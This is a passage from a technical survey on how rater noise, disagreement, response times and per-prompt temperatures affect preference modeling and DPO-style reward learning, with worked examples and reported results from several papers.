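In the earlier example, raters picked the better tone less often on technical questions than in casual chat, either because technical answers are harder to judge or because tone matters less in them. Other data can help decide between such explanations, but each type requires assuming that something stays the same between contexts.

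### Asking the same rater twice

Repeated labels from the same rater can distinguish a rater's own inconsistency from disagreement between raters. Suppose the longer of two responses wins 65% of choices. If every rater picks it 65% of the time, two answers match 55% of the time, whether they come from one rater or two. Suppose instead that 70% of raters pick the longer response 88% of the time and the other 30% pick the shorter one 88% of the time. Answers from two raters still match 55% of the time, but two answers from the same rater match 79% of the time.

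This assumes that raters neither remember their first answer nor change their minds. Raters who remember look more consistent than they are, and a change of mind looks like noise. However many times a rater answers, we can estimate only the product of scale and gap.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small repeated-choice test. Participants compared two answers to one of their past ChatGPT queries. A language model had written one of the answers with access to the participant's personal details. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

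| First judgement | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Raters who picked the better response 80% of the time on every pair would produce a matching rate of 68%, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The difference between the first two rows is in the expected direction, but its standard error is about 11 percentage points, even before allowing for the small number of people. The researchers nevertheless dropped the "slightly better" judgements when they trained and tested their reward model, which left 291 pairs. A rater who is nearly indifferent should be inconsistent, so dropping these judgements also removes most of the evidence about small gaps.

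Raters were more consistent with themselves in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where they scored the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order after a long delay, every score was within one point of the first. Random scores would be that close about half the time. Different raters agreed less, with rank correlations of 0.69 for similarity of form and 0.45 for similarity of meaning. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to come from stable differences between people, although judging similarity is a different task from choosing the better response.

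### Asking several raters about the same pair

Many datasets collect one label per pair from each of several people. These labels show how often people disagree, but not why. If four raters have the same values and each picks the better response 88% of the time, they will disagree on 40% of pairs through noise alone.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the reasons behind such splits in MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. They counted a pair as diverging if raters favored different responses, unless every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

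The researchers drew up a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each. A pair could have several causes.

| Apparent cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
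| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences, rather than raters' mistakes, cause most disagreements. This is plausible for many of their examples. In one, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. But the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and classified only pairs on which raters diverged. Responses also differ in length on many pairs where all raters agree, so the 38% does not measure how often length caused a split.

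They also trained reward models on these data, starting from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the majority label in MultiPref gave its favored response an average probability of 79% on pairs where raters agreed and 80% on pairs where they diverged. Training on every individual label lowered both figures to about 66%. The size of the predicted gap was slightly worse than chance at identifying diverging pairs, with an AUROC of 0.44 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

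A model that predicted both a mean and a variance for each response's reward scored 0.62, with about the same accuracy on individual choices. It was trained on ties and on labels of slight and strong preference as well as on choices. An earlier model of the same type, trained only on which response won, scored 0.55 and predicted 53% of choices correctly. Adding a variance therefore helped little without the richer labels.

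### Response times

People tend to take longer over close calls. A rater who is consistent because they strongly prefer one option should therefore answer quickly, while one who is consistent through careful thought should answer slowly.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can reveal which option a person prefers without assuming a particular shape for the noise distribution. Suppose that on each trial a rater perceives a gap $v$, which equals the true gap $D$ plus noise that averages zero. The rater picks the first response if $v$ is positive and the second if it is negative, and answers faster the further $v$ is from zero. There is then some threshold $t$ such that the rater picks the first response within five seconds when $v$ is above $t$, and the second within five seconds when $v$ is below $-t$.

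Now suppose that at every time limit, more trials have ended in a choice of the first response than of the second. Perceived gaps in its favor must then be more common than equally large gaps against it, whatever the size, so their average is positive:

$$D = \mathbb{E}[v] = \int_0^\infty \big[P(v > x) - P(v < -x)\big]\,dx > 0.$$

A majority of choices is not enough to show this, because the first response might win 60% of trials by a little and lose the other 40% by a lot. The quickest answers would then favor the second response.

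If the noise is also symmetric, response times can show which of two gaps is larger. Half of all perceived gaps then exceed $D$, so half of all trials have ended in a choice of the better response by the time a perceived gap of exactly $D$ would lead to a choice. For example, raters pick the better response 88% of the time both on a pair with a gap of 1 and a scale of 2 and on a pair with a gap of 4 and a scale of 0.5. If a perceived gap of $v$ takes $12/(1+v)$ seconds, half of all trials on the first pair end in a choice of the better response within 6 seconds. On the second pair this takes 2.4 seconds, which shows that the second pair has the larger gap.

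The comparison works only if perceived gap and response time are related in the same way for both pairs. If that relationship can differ between contexts, a modeller can double the gaps and the noise in one context and adjust its relationship to match, without changing any choices or response times. This is a serious limitation for language-model responses, because long or technical texts take longer to read regardless of how much the rater cares.

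#### Haste, indifference and difficulty

The main reward-learning methods that use response times assume a drift-diffusion model. Evidence for the first response builds up at an average rate $D$, with random fluctuations, until it reaches an upper barrier at $a$ or a lower one at $-a$. The rater then picks the first or the second response. A cautious rater has a high barrier. If the fluctuations have a standard size of 1, the choice probability and the average decision time are

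$$P(\text{first}) = \sigma(2aD), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a}{D}\tanh(aD).$$

The first equation is the Bradley–Terry model with a scale of $2a$, so in this model caution determines the scale. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, code the choice $Y$ as 1 for the first response and −1 for the second, and divide its average by the average time:

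$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]} = \frac{D}{a}.$$

Choices alone give $2aD$, which grows with caution, while this ratio shrinks with it. Suppose the careful rater has a scale of 2, the hurried one has a scale of 0.5, and both see a gap of 1, so their barriers are 1 and 0.25. Choices alone imply gaps of 2 and 0.5, and the ratio implies gaps of 1 and 4. A modeller who pooled both raters and used only the ratio would therefore replace a bias towards careful raters with one towards hurried raters. Multiplying the two measures cancels the barrier. If $L$ is the log-odds of the choice and $R$ is the ratio, a gap that favors the first response equals $\sqrt{LR/2}$, which is 1 for both raters.

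Response times can therefore distinguish haste from indifference, but not indifference from difficulty, because a hard question makes the evidence noisier. The table shows the model applied to the ratings of tone, with time in arbitrary units.

| Situation | Gap | Barrier | Evidence noise | Better tone chosen | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Technical, rater in a hurry | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 62% | 0.06 |
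| Technical, tone matters less | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 62% | 0.98 |
| Technical, tone is harder to judge | 1 | 4 | 4 | 62% | 0.98 |

Hurried raters are easy to recognize because they answer much faster. The last two rows have the same distribution of choices and times, not just the same averages, because dividing the gap, the barrier and the evidence noise by 4 turns the last row into the one above it. Methods that fix the evidence noise at 1 assume that no context is intrinsically harder to judge, which is often what is in dispute.

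#### Results so far

Li and colleagues fitted the diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices and response times. They then simulated those participants while an algorithm searched for each one's favorite option within a limited total time. Adding decision times made the algorithm pick the wrong option less often in all three datasets. A version that cancelled the barrier performed less consistently, but cancelling it had no advantage in these simulations because each involved one person with one barrier.

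Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extend the approach to neural reward models and to pairs that raters see only once. With the barrier set to 1, they minimise the average of

$$\big(Y - (T - t)\,r_0 - r\,t\big)^2,$$

where $t$ is a prediction of the average decision time for the pair, $r_0$ is a rough first estimate of the gap and $r$ is the gap to be learned. The term $(T-t)\,r_0$ corrects for errors in $t$, so that small ones hardly affect the result.

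Response times help most on lopsided pairs, where nearly everyone makes the same choice. According to the paper's formulas, when raters pick the better response in 73% of comparisons, recording the response time adds about 18% to the information in each comparison. When they pick it in 98% of comparisons, one comparison with its response time gives nearly as much information as seven without. In one simulation with 2,000 pairs, using response times reduced the mean squared error of the rewards from 13.1 to 9.3 at a barrier of 0.5, and from 20.2 to 10.1 at a barrier of 2.5. All the choices and response times were simulated from the diffusion model, even in a test with real images, so these results show how much response times could help if people behaved as the model assumes.

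Raters also spend time reading before they start to decide, and the modeller has to subtract that time. Sawarni and colleagues state that a small error in this subtraction has only a second-order effect on the rewards, but their proof does not establish this. The error shifts the recorded time $T$ and its predicted average $t$ equally, so it cancels in the correction term $T - t$ but remains in $r\,t$. If raters decide in 5 seconds and the modeller fails to subtract another 5 seconds of reading, the inferred reward gap is half the true one. Li and colleagues found that ignoring this delay made little difference to finding a person's favorite option, but finding the favorite depends more on the order of the rewards than on their size.

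*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used real response times from MultiPref. Its method compares times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by one rater, and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger reward gaps. It uses only the order of the times, so it does not need a diffusion model. In simulations it matched a Bradley–Terry model while using 61% to 83% of the data, but the real response times did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this is because MultiPref's raters also had to record the strength of their preference and justify it, which lengthened the times.

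When the same method ranked pairs by how much the four raters agreed, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, rose by 3.0 percentage points. Ranking by the raters' stated preference strength raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement is useful for training, but like choices, it depends on scale times gap, so using it to measure preference strength assumes equal noise on every pair.

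de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how people read. They blurred the text of 1,000 response pairs, and raters had to move a mouse over the words to reveal them. Three people judged each pair. Longer reading times went with lower agreement, as one would expect if close calls take longer. But going back to reread a response, which also takes time, went with higher agreement. A long response time can therefore reflect either a close call or a careful rater, and these have opposite implications for consistency.

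### Anchors

An anchor is something whose worth the modeller assumes to be the same in every context. The earlier example used tone as an anchor when it assumed that better tone was worth as much on technical questions as in chat. Money may be easier to defend. Suppose a survey asks people to choose between a correct answer and a wrong one that comes with a payment of $b$ dollars. If a dollar is worth 1 and the correct answer is worth $c$ more than the wrong one, the probability of choosing the correct answer is

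$$\sigma\big(s(c - b)\big).$$

People split evenly when $b = c$, whatever the scale. The payment at which they split evenly measures the value of correctness, and how sharply their choices change with the payment around that point measures the noise.

Offering people one dollar to choose the wrong answer can distinguish the two readings of the technical questions. If noise was four times higher than in chat, correctness is worth $2 and the scale is 0.5, so 62% of people would refuse the dollar. If noise was the same as in chat, correctness is worth $0.50 and the scale is 2, so only 27% would refuse it.

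The payment must be part of the same choice as the quality it measures. Separate questions about money would show only how consistently people choose between sums of money, which is much easier than checking facts. The method also assumes that the offer does not change how carefully people read and that a dollar is worth the same to everyone being compared. The second assumption is reasonable when comparing one person's answers to two kinds of question, but not when comparing rich and poor raters.

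Some studies include pairs of identical responses as attention checks, but these pairs cannot anchor the scale, because choices carry no information about noise when the reward gap is zero.

### Changing only the conditions of judgement

An experimenter can also keep the responses fixed and randomly assign raters to different conditions, such as a time limit or a late position in a long session. Random assignment makes the groups' values the same on average at the start. If the condition affects only noise, it should multiply the log-odds of every pair by the same factor.

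Suppose that without a time limit raters pick the better tone 88% of the time and the correct answer 73% of the time. If a time limit only halved the scale, these figures would fall to 73% and 62%. If tone instead stayed at 88% and correctness fell to 55%, no single change in scale could explain the result. The limit would have made raters neglect correctness in particular, and the modeller would have to decide whether the hurried or the unhurried choices better represent the raters' values.

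Researchers can test difficulty in the same way, for instance by giving half the raters a reference answer. Suppose this raises the rate of correct choices from 73% to 98%, which raises the log-odds from about 1 to about 4. If the reference answer changes only the ease of judging, the scale without it was about a quarter as large. The lower rate without it would then be due to the difficulty of judging rather than a weaker preference for correctness.

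Economists have studied how complexity affects noise in surveys, usually by making the scale a function of the question's features. Swait and Adamowicz (2001) used entropy, which measures how evenly the choice probabilities are spread across the options. DeShazo and Fermo (2002) used features such as the number of options and attributes. The second approach is easier to apply to reward models, with length or the number of factual claims in place of attributes. With only two responses, entropy depends only on the choice probability, so a scale based on it changes the shape of the choice curve without adding a separate measure of difficulty.

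Hess and Rose exempt models with measured causes of noise from their criticism of random scales. But they warn that an omitted difference in values can still appear as a difference in noise in these models. For example, questions with many attributes may also concern different subjects from questions with few, and people may care about those subjects to different degrees.

They also think that separation should be possible when a second set of measurements depends on the scale, and cite work by Hess and Stathopoulos (2011). In a simple version, each rater has an unobserved level of engagement $e$, which determines both the scale and some other measurement $m$, such as a score on attention checks:

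$$s = e^{\tau e}, \qquad m = \lambda e + \text{error}.$$

Here $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are coefficients to estimate. If raters with high scores on $m$ choose more consistently, the model attributes the difference to engagement. That attribution is correct only if engagement is unrelated to how much people care about the responses. Someone may pay more attention because they care a lot about medical advice, and $m$ would then reflect both their attention and how much they care.

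### How noise varies by item, rater and situation

There is good evidence that consistency depends on the item, but less evidence that the scale does. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared harmfulness ratings for three pairs of prompts that they judged to have the same meaning. The same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of 281 cases. One rater gave a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Differences in value are unlikely to explain these gaps, since the content was nearly the same. But three pairs are too few to show which features of a prompt make judgements noisy.

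Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater gave different scores to the same prompt and response. One person rated a greeting and its routine reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 cases as "non-attitudes", in which the rater had no real opinion, and 14 as opinions formed on the spot. They report that content type strongly predicted the classification, but they had used content to distinguish the two categories. They also selected cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 44 cases cannot be used to estimate how often raters are inconsistent.

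The evidence for differences between raters is stronger. The tasks studied by Shejole and colleagues and by Aczel and colleagues left little room for differences in taste, so raters who did worse on them were probably less careful or less able. But these tasks are simpler than judging a language model's advice.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of harmfulness raters gave ratings 13 points higher on average. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They interpret this as evidence that inconsistent raters err towards leniency. Part of the relationship may be a ceiling effect, because a rater who gives almost every prompt a score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

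They also found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral measures explained little or none of the variation in raters' consistency. This is a problem for reward models that predict a rater's scale from such characteristics, like the one Liu and colleagues fitted to PRISM. Estimating each rater's scale from repeated judgements therefore has better support.

The clearest evidence that choice noise varies between situations comes from a small user study by Ghosal and colleagues. Participants made more errors when steering than when comparing paths, and differences in preference cannot explain this because the researchers told them what to value. But the two tasks differed in more than time pressure, so time pressure may not be the only cause.

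Evidence on fatigue is weaker. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. Long runs became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. The annotators may have stopped thinking about each text, but a change in the texts could also lengthen the runs. For example, if three equally common labels appear in random order, the average run is 1.5 labels long, but it is 1.8 if one label accounts for 60% of texts and the others for 20% each.

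Randomising the order of the items would remove this problem. If raters also judged some pairs twice, at random points in a session, the modeller could compare how consistent early and late judgements of the same pairs were. A general decline in consistency would be evidence of fatigue, because the raters and responses would be the same throughout.

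## Letting noise vary by prompt or by comparison in language-model training

Most datasets for training language models have one label per pair and little information about the rater, so some researchers let the scale depend on the prompt or the comparison instead. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) raises DPO's $\beta$ for batches in which the model being trained already gives the winners much higher implicit rewards than the losers. This adjusts training rather than modeling choice, because a comparison's $\beta$ depends on which other comparisons are in its batch. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2024) also adjusts training. It divides each pair's reward gap by a factor specific to that pair and multiplies the loss by the same factor. The factor is larger for clearer preferences, whereas a temperature would be larger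 for noisier ones. With the factor limited to between 0.1 and 5, a pair on which 73% of raters agree can get a gap of 0.1, compared with 1 in the Bradley–Terry model, and a pair on which 88% agree can get a gap of 10, compared with 2. *MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) changes the model of choice itself. It multiplies the reward gap by a scale that is high for prompts such as "1 + 1 = ?" and low for prompts such as one asking which US city is best to live in.

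Since choices alone cannot determine a scale for each prompt, Chen and colleagues estimate it from the entropy of the language model's next-word predictions. This assumes that raters disagree most where entropy is highest. Entropy can be high for a poem request because many answers are possible, but raters may still agree on which of two poems is better.

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the method as giving less weight to prompts with dispersed preferences. This is accurate early in training, because while the reward gap is zero, the gradient of the loss is half the scale, so halving the scale halves each label's effect. A low scale enlarges the gap only if training continues until the gap fits the raters' choices, so in a short run it acts mostly like a low weight.

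### A temperature for each prompt

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use an extra piece of information to estimate noise. Each comparison in the HelpSteer3 dataset comes with a rating from 1 to 3 of how strongly the winner was preferred. They turn this rating into a margin $m$ and replace $\sigma(D)$ in the loss with $\sigma(D - m)$, so a strongly preferred response has to lead by more before the loss becomes small. They then let a temperature $q$ vary from prompt to prompt. (They call $q$ a scale, but a high $q$ means noisy choices.)

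The method has four steps:

1. Divide the prompts into five groups and train five pilot models by DPO with margins and a constant temperature of 1. Each pilot skips one group.
2. Use each pilot to calculate reward gaps for the group it skipped. The gap $B$ is positive when the pilot agrees with the label.
3. Fit a small neural network that predicts $q$ from the prompt, by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma\big((B-m)/q\big)$ plus a penalty that pulls $q$ towards 1.
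4. Freeze the network and train the final model on all the comparisons, with $q$ in the loss.

The third step raises the temperature of prompts where the pilots' gaps fall short of the margins. With a margin of 2 and a gap of 1, raising the temperature $q$ from 1 to 2 lowers the loss from 1.31 to 0.97. With the same margin and a gap of 3, lowering $q$ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.13. Noisy labels would produce a high temperature because they often contradict the pilots, but so would a type of prompt the pilots have not learned to handle.

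The network can only produce temperatures between 0.5 and 2, and their geometric mean over the training prompts is always 1. The second restriction prevents the network from lowering the loss by raising every temperature. An earlier version lacked this restriction and trained the temperature and the final model together. In that version, most gaps fell short of their margins and the average temperature rose to 1.99.

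Response length can also distort the estimate. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens (words or parts of words), so the gaps can vary more on prompts whose responses vary more in length. Khorasani and colleagues prove for a simplified case that this alone gives such prompts a higher temperature. Their most successful variant therefore divides each response's reward by the response's token count, both when fitting $q$ and when training the final model.

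#### Where the margin goes

The final loss can subtract the margin before or after dividing by the temperature:

$$\text{inside: } \sigma\!\left(\frac{D-m}{q}\right), \qquad \text{outside: } \sigma\!\left(\frac{D}{q}-m\right).$$

The table shows the difference for a reward gap of 3 and a margin of 2.

| Temperature | Probability, margin inside | Probability, margin outside | Gap needed for 50%, inside | Gap needed for 50%, outside |
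|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 98% | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 62% | 38% | 2 | 4 |

With the margin inside, the temperature changes only how sharply the loss responds to a gap above or below 2. With the margin outside, a noisier prompt also requires a larger gap. The inside version fits raters who say "much better" when one response is worth a fixed amount more than the other, and the outside version fits raters who say it when the difference is large compared with their own uncertainty.

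In either version, the formula gives the probability that a rater perceives a gap larger than the margin, not the probability of choosing a response. The probabilities for the two responses in a pair add up to less than one because the perceived gap may be smaller than the margin, whichever response it favors.

#### What the margins can identify

Margins can make the temperature identifiable, but only if they are inside the division. Take one pair with a gap of 3, on a prompt with a temperature of 2. Suppose we know the number inside the logistic function for a margin of 1 and for a margin of 2, and call these numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$. With the margin inside,

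$$u_1 = \frac{3-1}{2} = 1, \qquad u_2 = \frac{3-2}{2} = 0.5.$$

The unknown gap cancels when we subtract one from the other, which leaves $u_1 - u_2 = (2-1)/q$. So

$$q = \frac{2-1}{1-0.5} = 2, \qquad D = q\,u_1 + 1 = 3.$$

A single margin would not be enough to determine both the gap and the temperature, because a gap of 3 with a temperature of 2 gives $u_1 = 1$, and so does a gap of 2 with a temperature of 1. If the margin is subtracted after the division, even two margins are not enough. The first example then gives 0.5 and −0.5. Their difference is 1 at any temperature, so the two values determine only $D/q$, which is 1.5.

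The margin is an amount of reward that the modeller assumes to be known. It fixes the unit for that prompt, as the cash payment did in the earlier survey example.

The general theorem is that any set of comparisons between responses to one prompt determines the temperature and the reward gaps, unless we can assign each response a number so that every margin equals the difference between the numbers of the two responses compared. Suppose A beats B with a margin of 1, B beats C with a margin of 1, and A beats C with a margin of 2. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 reproduce all three margins, so the temperature remains unknown. If the last margin were also 1, no such numbers would exist. Adding the values of $u$ for the first two comparisons and subtracting the third would then cancel the rewards and leave $-1/q$.

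Khorasani and colleagues say that this theorem does not show that their method recovers the noise, because it assumes that the values of $u$ are known, whereas a dataset contains only choices and stated strengths. Few prompts have the comparisons that the theorem requires. Of the 22,756 training prompts in HelpSteer3, 22,112 have only one pair of distinct responses, and just 12 meet the theorem's condition. None of the 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 do. The estimated temperatures therefore depend on how well the network generalises from one prompt to another.

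The theorem also requires a margin of 2 to be worth the same on every prompt. Stated strength is somewhat informative. When the other raters of a HelpSteer3 pair all favored the same response, the remaining rater agreed with them in 96.4% of cases if their average strength was low and in 100% if it was high. But this would happen whether strength reflects the reward gap itself or the gap relative to noise, so we can't use it to determine whether the margin belongs inside or outside.

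#### Results

Khorasani and colleagues trained Llama models with one billion and eight billion parameters on HelpSteer3. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 then compared each model's answers to 800 prompts with those of a model of the same size trained by ordinary DPO. The table gives the percentage of wins, counting a tie as half a win.

| Training method | 1 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Margins, constant temperature | 50.6 | 54.8 |
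| Varying temperature, margin outside | 56.9 | 53.3 |
| Varying temperature, margin inside | 55.9 | 55.8 |
| Rewards per token, margin inside, constant temperature | not reported | 56.6 |
| Rewards per token, margin inside, varying temperature | 61.5 | 65.3 |

The last two rows are the best test of the varying temperature, because the two larger models differ in nothing else. The win rate was 56.6% (95% interval 53.1% to 60.0%) with a constant temperature and 65.3% (62.0% to 68.6%) with a varying one. When the judge compared the two models directly, the one with the varying temperature won 57.7% of the time. It also did better on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, where GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-adjusted win rate was 21.6%, against 17.8% for the constant temperature and 16.4% for ordinary DPO.

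Without per-token rewards, varying the temperature helped the smaller model by five or six percentage points but made little difference to the larger one. All the models in the table come from a single random seed, and the intervals reflect only the choice of test prompts, so they don't measure how much retraining would change the results. The main judge is a reward model, so the 65.3% figure measures agreement with its scores rather than with people.

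Khorasani and colleagues warn that the fitted temperature may reflect difficult tasks, unclear instructions or errors by the pilots rather than annotation noise. Another of their experiments supports this warning, since it suggests that a temperature can improve training while containing almost no information about how much raters disagree. They trained a network to predict the spread of raters' judgements of a pair, and set the temperature from its predictions. On prompts the network had not seen, the correlation between predicted and actual spread was only 0.015. Yet a small model trained with these temperatures beat ordinary DPO 54.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% for margins alone.

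Their tests of earlier methods call for some caution. An eight-billion-parameter model trained with β-DPO won only 8.7% of comparisons and wrote answers more than twice as long. But their formula adjusts $\beta$ using raw differences in log-probability, whereas Wu and colleagues first multiply these differences by the baseline $\beta$, here 0.05. At the same setting, their version therefore adjusts $\beta$ 20 times as strongly. Wu and colleagues had already found that large adjustments can be harmful. When 40% of their pairs were easy to tell apart, using a separate $\beta$ for each comparison reduced the win rate from 29% to 17%, while using one $\beta$ per batch raised it to 35%.

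### MixDPO: a random scale for each comparison

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, do not try to predict which comparisons are noisy. They assume that each comparison has its own $\beta$, drawn at random from a distribution, and average the choice probability over that distribution:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big].$$

As before, $\Delta$ is how much more training has raised the winner's log-probability than the loser's. The distribution is either lognormal or gamma, and the method learns its parameters along with the language model. The lognormal version approximates the average with 16 random draws. The gamma version has an exact formula that requires a special function. Compared with ordinary DPO, training takes about 2% longer with the lognormal distribution and 10% longer with the gamma.

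Averaging over draws of the scale reduces the influence of surprising labels. Suppose half the draws have a scale of 2 and half have a scale of 0.5. If a label contradicts a fitted gap of 4, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is 0.44, compared with 1.24 at a fixed scale of 1.25. The gradient is smaller because a choice that a careful rater would almost never make is probably a careless one. If the label agrees with the gap, the gradient is 0.028 instead of 0.008, so training continues to widen gaps that are already large.

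Imai and colleagues tested the method on PRISM, the English examples in the multilingual Community Alignment dataset, and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training, and the table shows the percentage of comparisons the trained model won.

| Dataset | Language model | DPO | Lognormal | Gamma |
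|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The gamma version scored 11.2 points above DPO in the first row but 11 and 17 points below it on the Anthropic data. The lognormal version was never worse than DPO in this table, although only its improvement in the first row was statistically significant.

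These results are not very stable. A fuller set of results in the same paper gives DPO a win rate of 58.7% on PRISM with Pythia, where the main table has 51.1%. The gamma version's advantage there is 5.3 points. A lognormal distribution with fixed parameters scored 63.5%, while the version that learned them at the recommended rate scored 61.0%. Learning how much the scale varies therefore does not seem to explain the improvement. When Khorasani and colleagues trained models on HelpSteer3 with the lognormal version, the models won 49.4% and 48.1% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, which is no improvement.

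#### What one label per draw can show

Because MixDPO draws a new scale for every label, the random scale changes only the shape of the choice curve. A good fit therefore cannot show that some raters are consistently careless or that some prompts are consistently hard. PRISM records who made each choice, so a version of MixDPO that draws one scale per rater could measure differences between raters.

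Imai and colleagues interpret the learned variance of $\beta$ as a measure of how much preference strength varies within a dataset. The variance fell quickly on the Anthropic data and more slowly on PRISM and Community Alignment, which they expected because those datasets have more varied raters and prompts. But the average $\beta$ also ended up lower on the Anthropic data. For a gamma distribution with a given shape, the variance is proportional to the square of the mean, so halving every $\beta$ cuts the variance to a quarter without changing the relative spread of the values. The standard deviation divided by the mean would be better for comparing datasets.

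The paper also reports that MixDPO preserves the preferences of subgroups, such as people with different levels of education. Its evidence is that the average difference in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses increased for these groups on PRISM. That can happen without the model getting any more comparisons right, because averaging over $\beta$ keeps widening differences that already favor the preferred response. The share of each group's choices that the model predicts correctly would be a more direct test.

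### A scale that depends on which response won

Horter and colleagues use a language model as a judge to decide which choices to trust. The judge estimates how likely it is that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias, such as sticking with a failing project because of money already spent. If this bias score is $b$, the scale is

$$s = \sigma\big(k(\theta - b)\big).$$

On the larger of the two datasets, $k$ is 30 and $\theta$ is 0.4, so a bias score of 0.3 gives a scale $s$ of 0.95 and a score of 0.5 gives 0.05. Training minimises $-\log\sigma\big(s(r_w - r_l)\big)$, so choices that look biased have little effect on the reward model.

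The larger dataset, CogBias, has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. For each question, the researchers paired the least biased answer with the most biased one. They simulated biased raters by including three labels favoring the biased answer for every label favoring the correct one. They fitted a reward model to these labels, used it to train a version of Mistral-7B, and tested the trained model on 2,900 new questions.

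| Biased labels per correct label | Correct answers, fixed scale of 1 | Correct answers, judged scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the language model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly. With three biased labels for each correct one, accuracy fell to about 1.7%, both at fixed scales of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 and at random scales. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts this result. If 25% of labels favor the correct answer, the best-fitting gap is $-1.10/s$, which favors the biased answer at every positive scale $s$. A language model trained to maximise the reward therefore gives the biased answer nearly every time.

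#### Probabilities that do not sum to one

The judged scale escapes this result because it depends on which response won. If $D$ is the reward of the correct answer minus that of the biased one, a label for the correct answer has a probability of $\sigma(0.95D)$ in the loss, and a label for the biased answer has a probability of $\sigma(-0.05D)$. With three biased labels for each correct one, the loss is

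$$-\log\sigma(0.95D) - 3\log\sigma(-0.05D).$$

This is convex in $D$, and its slope at zero is negative, $(3 \times 0.05 - 0.95)/2$. The best gap is therefore positive, about 2.5. In general, one correct label outweighs $n$ biased ones if its scale is more than $n$ times theirs.

But at a gap of 2.5 the two probabilities are 91% and 47%, which add to 138%. At a gap of −2.5 they add to 62%. A rater has to pick one of the two answers, so no rater could choose with these probabilities. The formula gives a weighted loss rather than a model of choice, and it favors positive gaps partly because the total probability is larger there.

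Dividing both numbers by their sum would make them proper probabilities but undo the correction. The probability of choosing the correct answer would then be above 50% whenever that answer had the higher reward. To match an observed share of 25%, the model would have to give the biased answer the higher reward again.

A choice model that includes the bias could explain why the correct answer gets only 25% of choices. If the correct answer is worth $D$ more than the wrong one, and the bias makes the wrong one look better by $a$, the probability of choosing the correct answer is $\sigma(D - a)$. A 25% share means that $D - a$ is −1.10, so if $a$ is 2, $D$ is 0.90. The choices determine only $D - a$, so estimating the size of the bias would require other information.

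#### The judge's contribution

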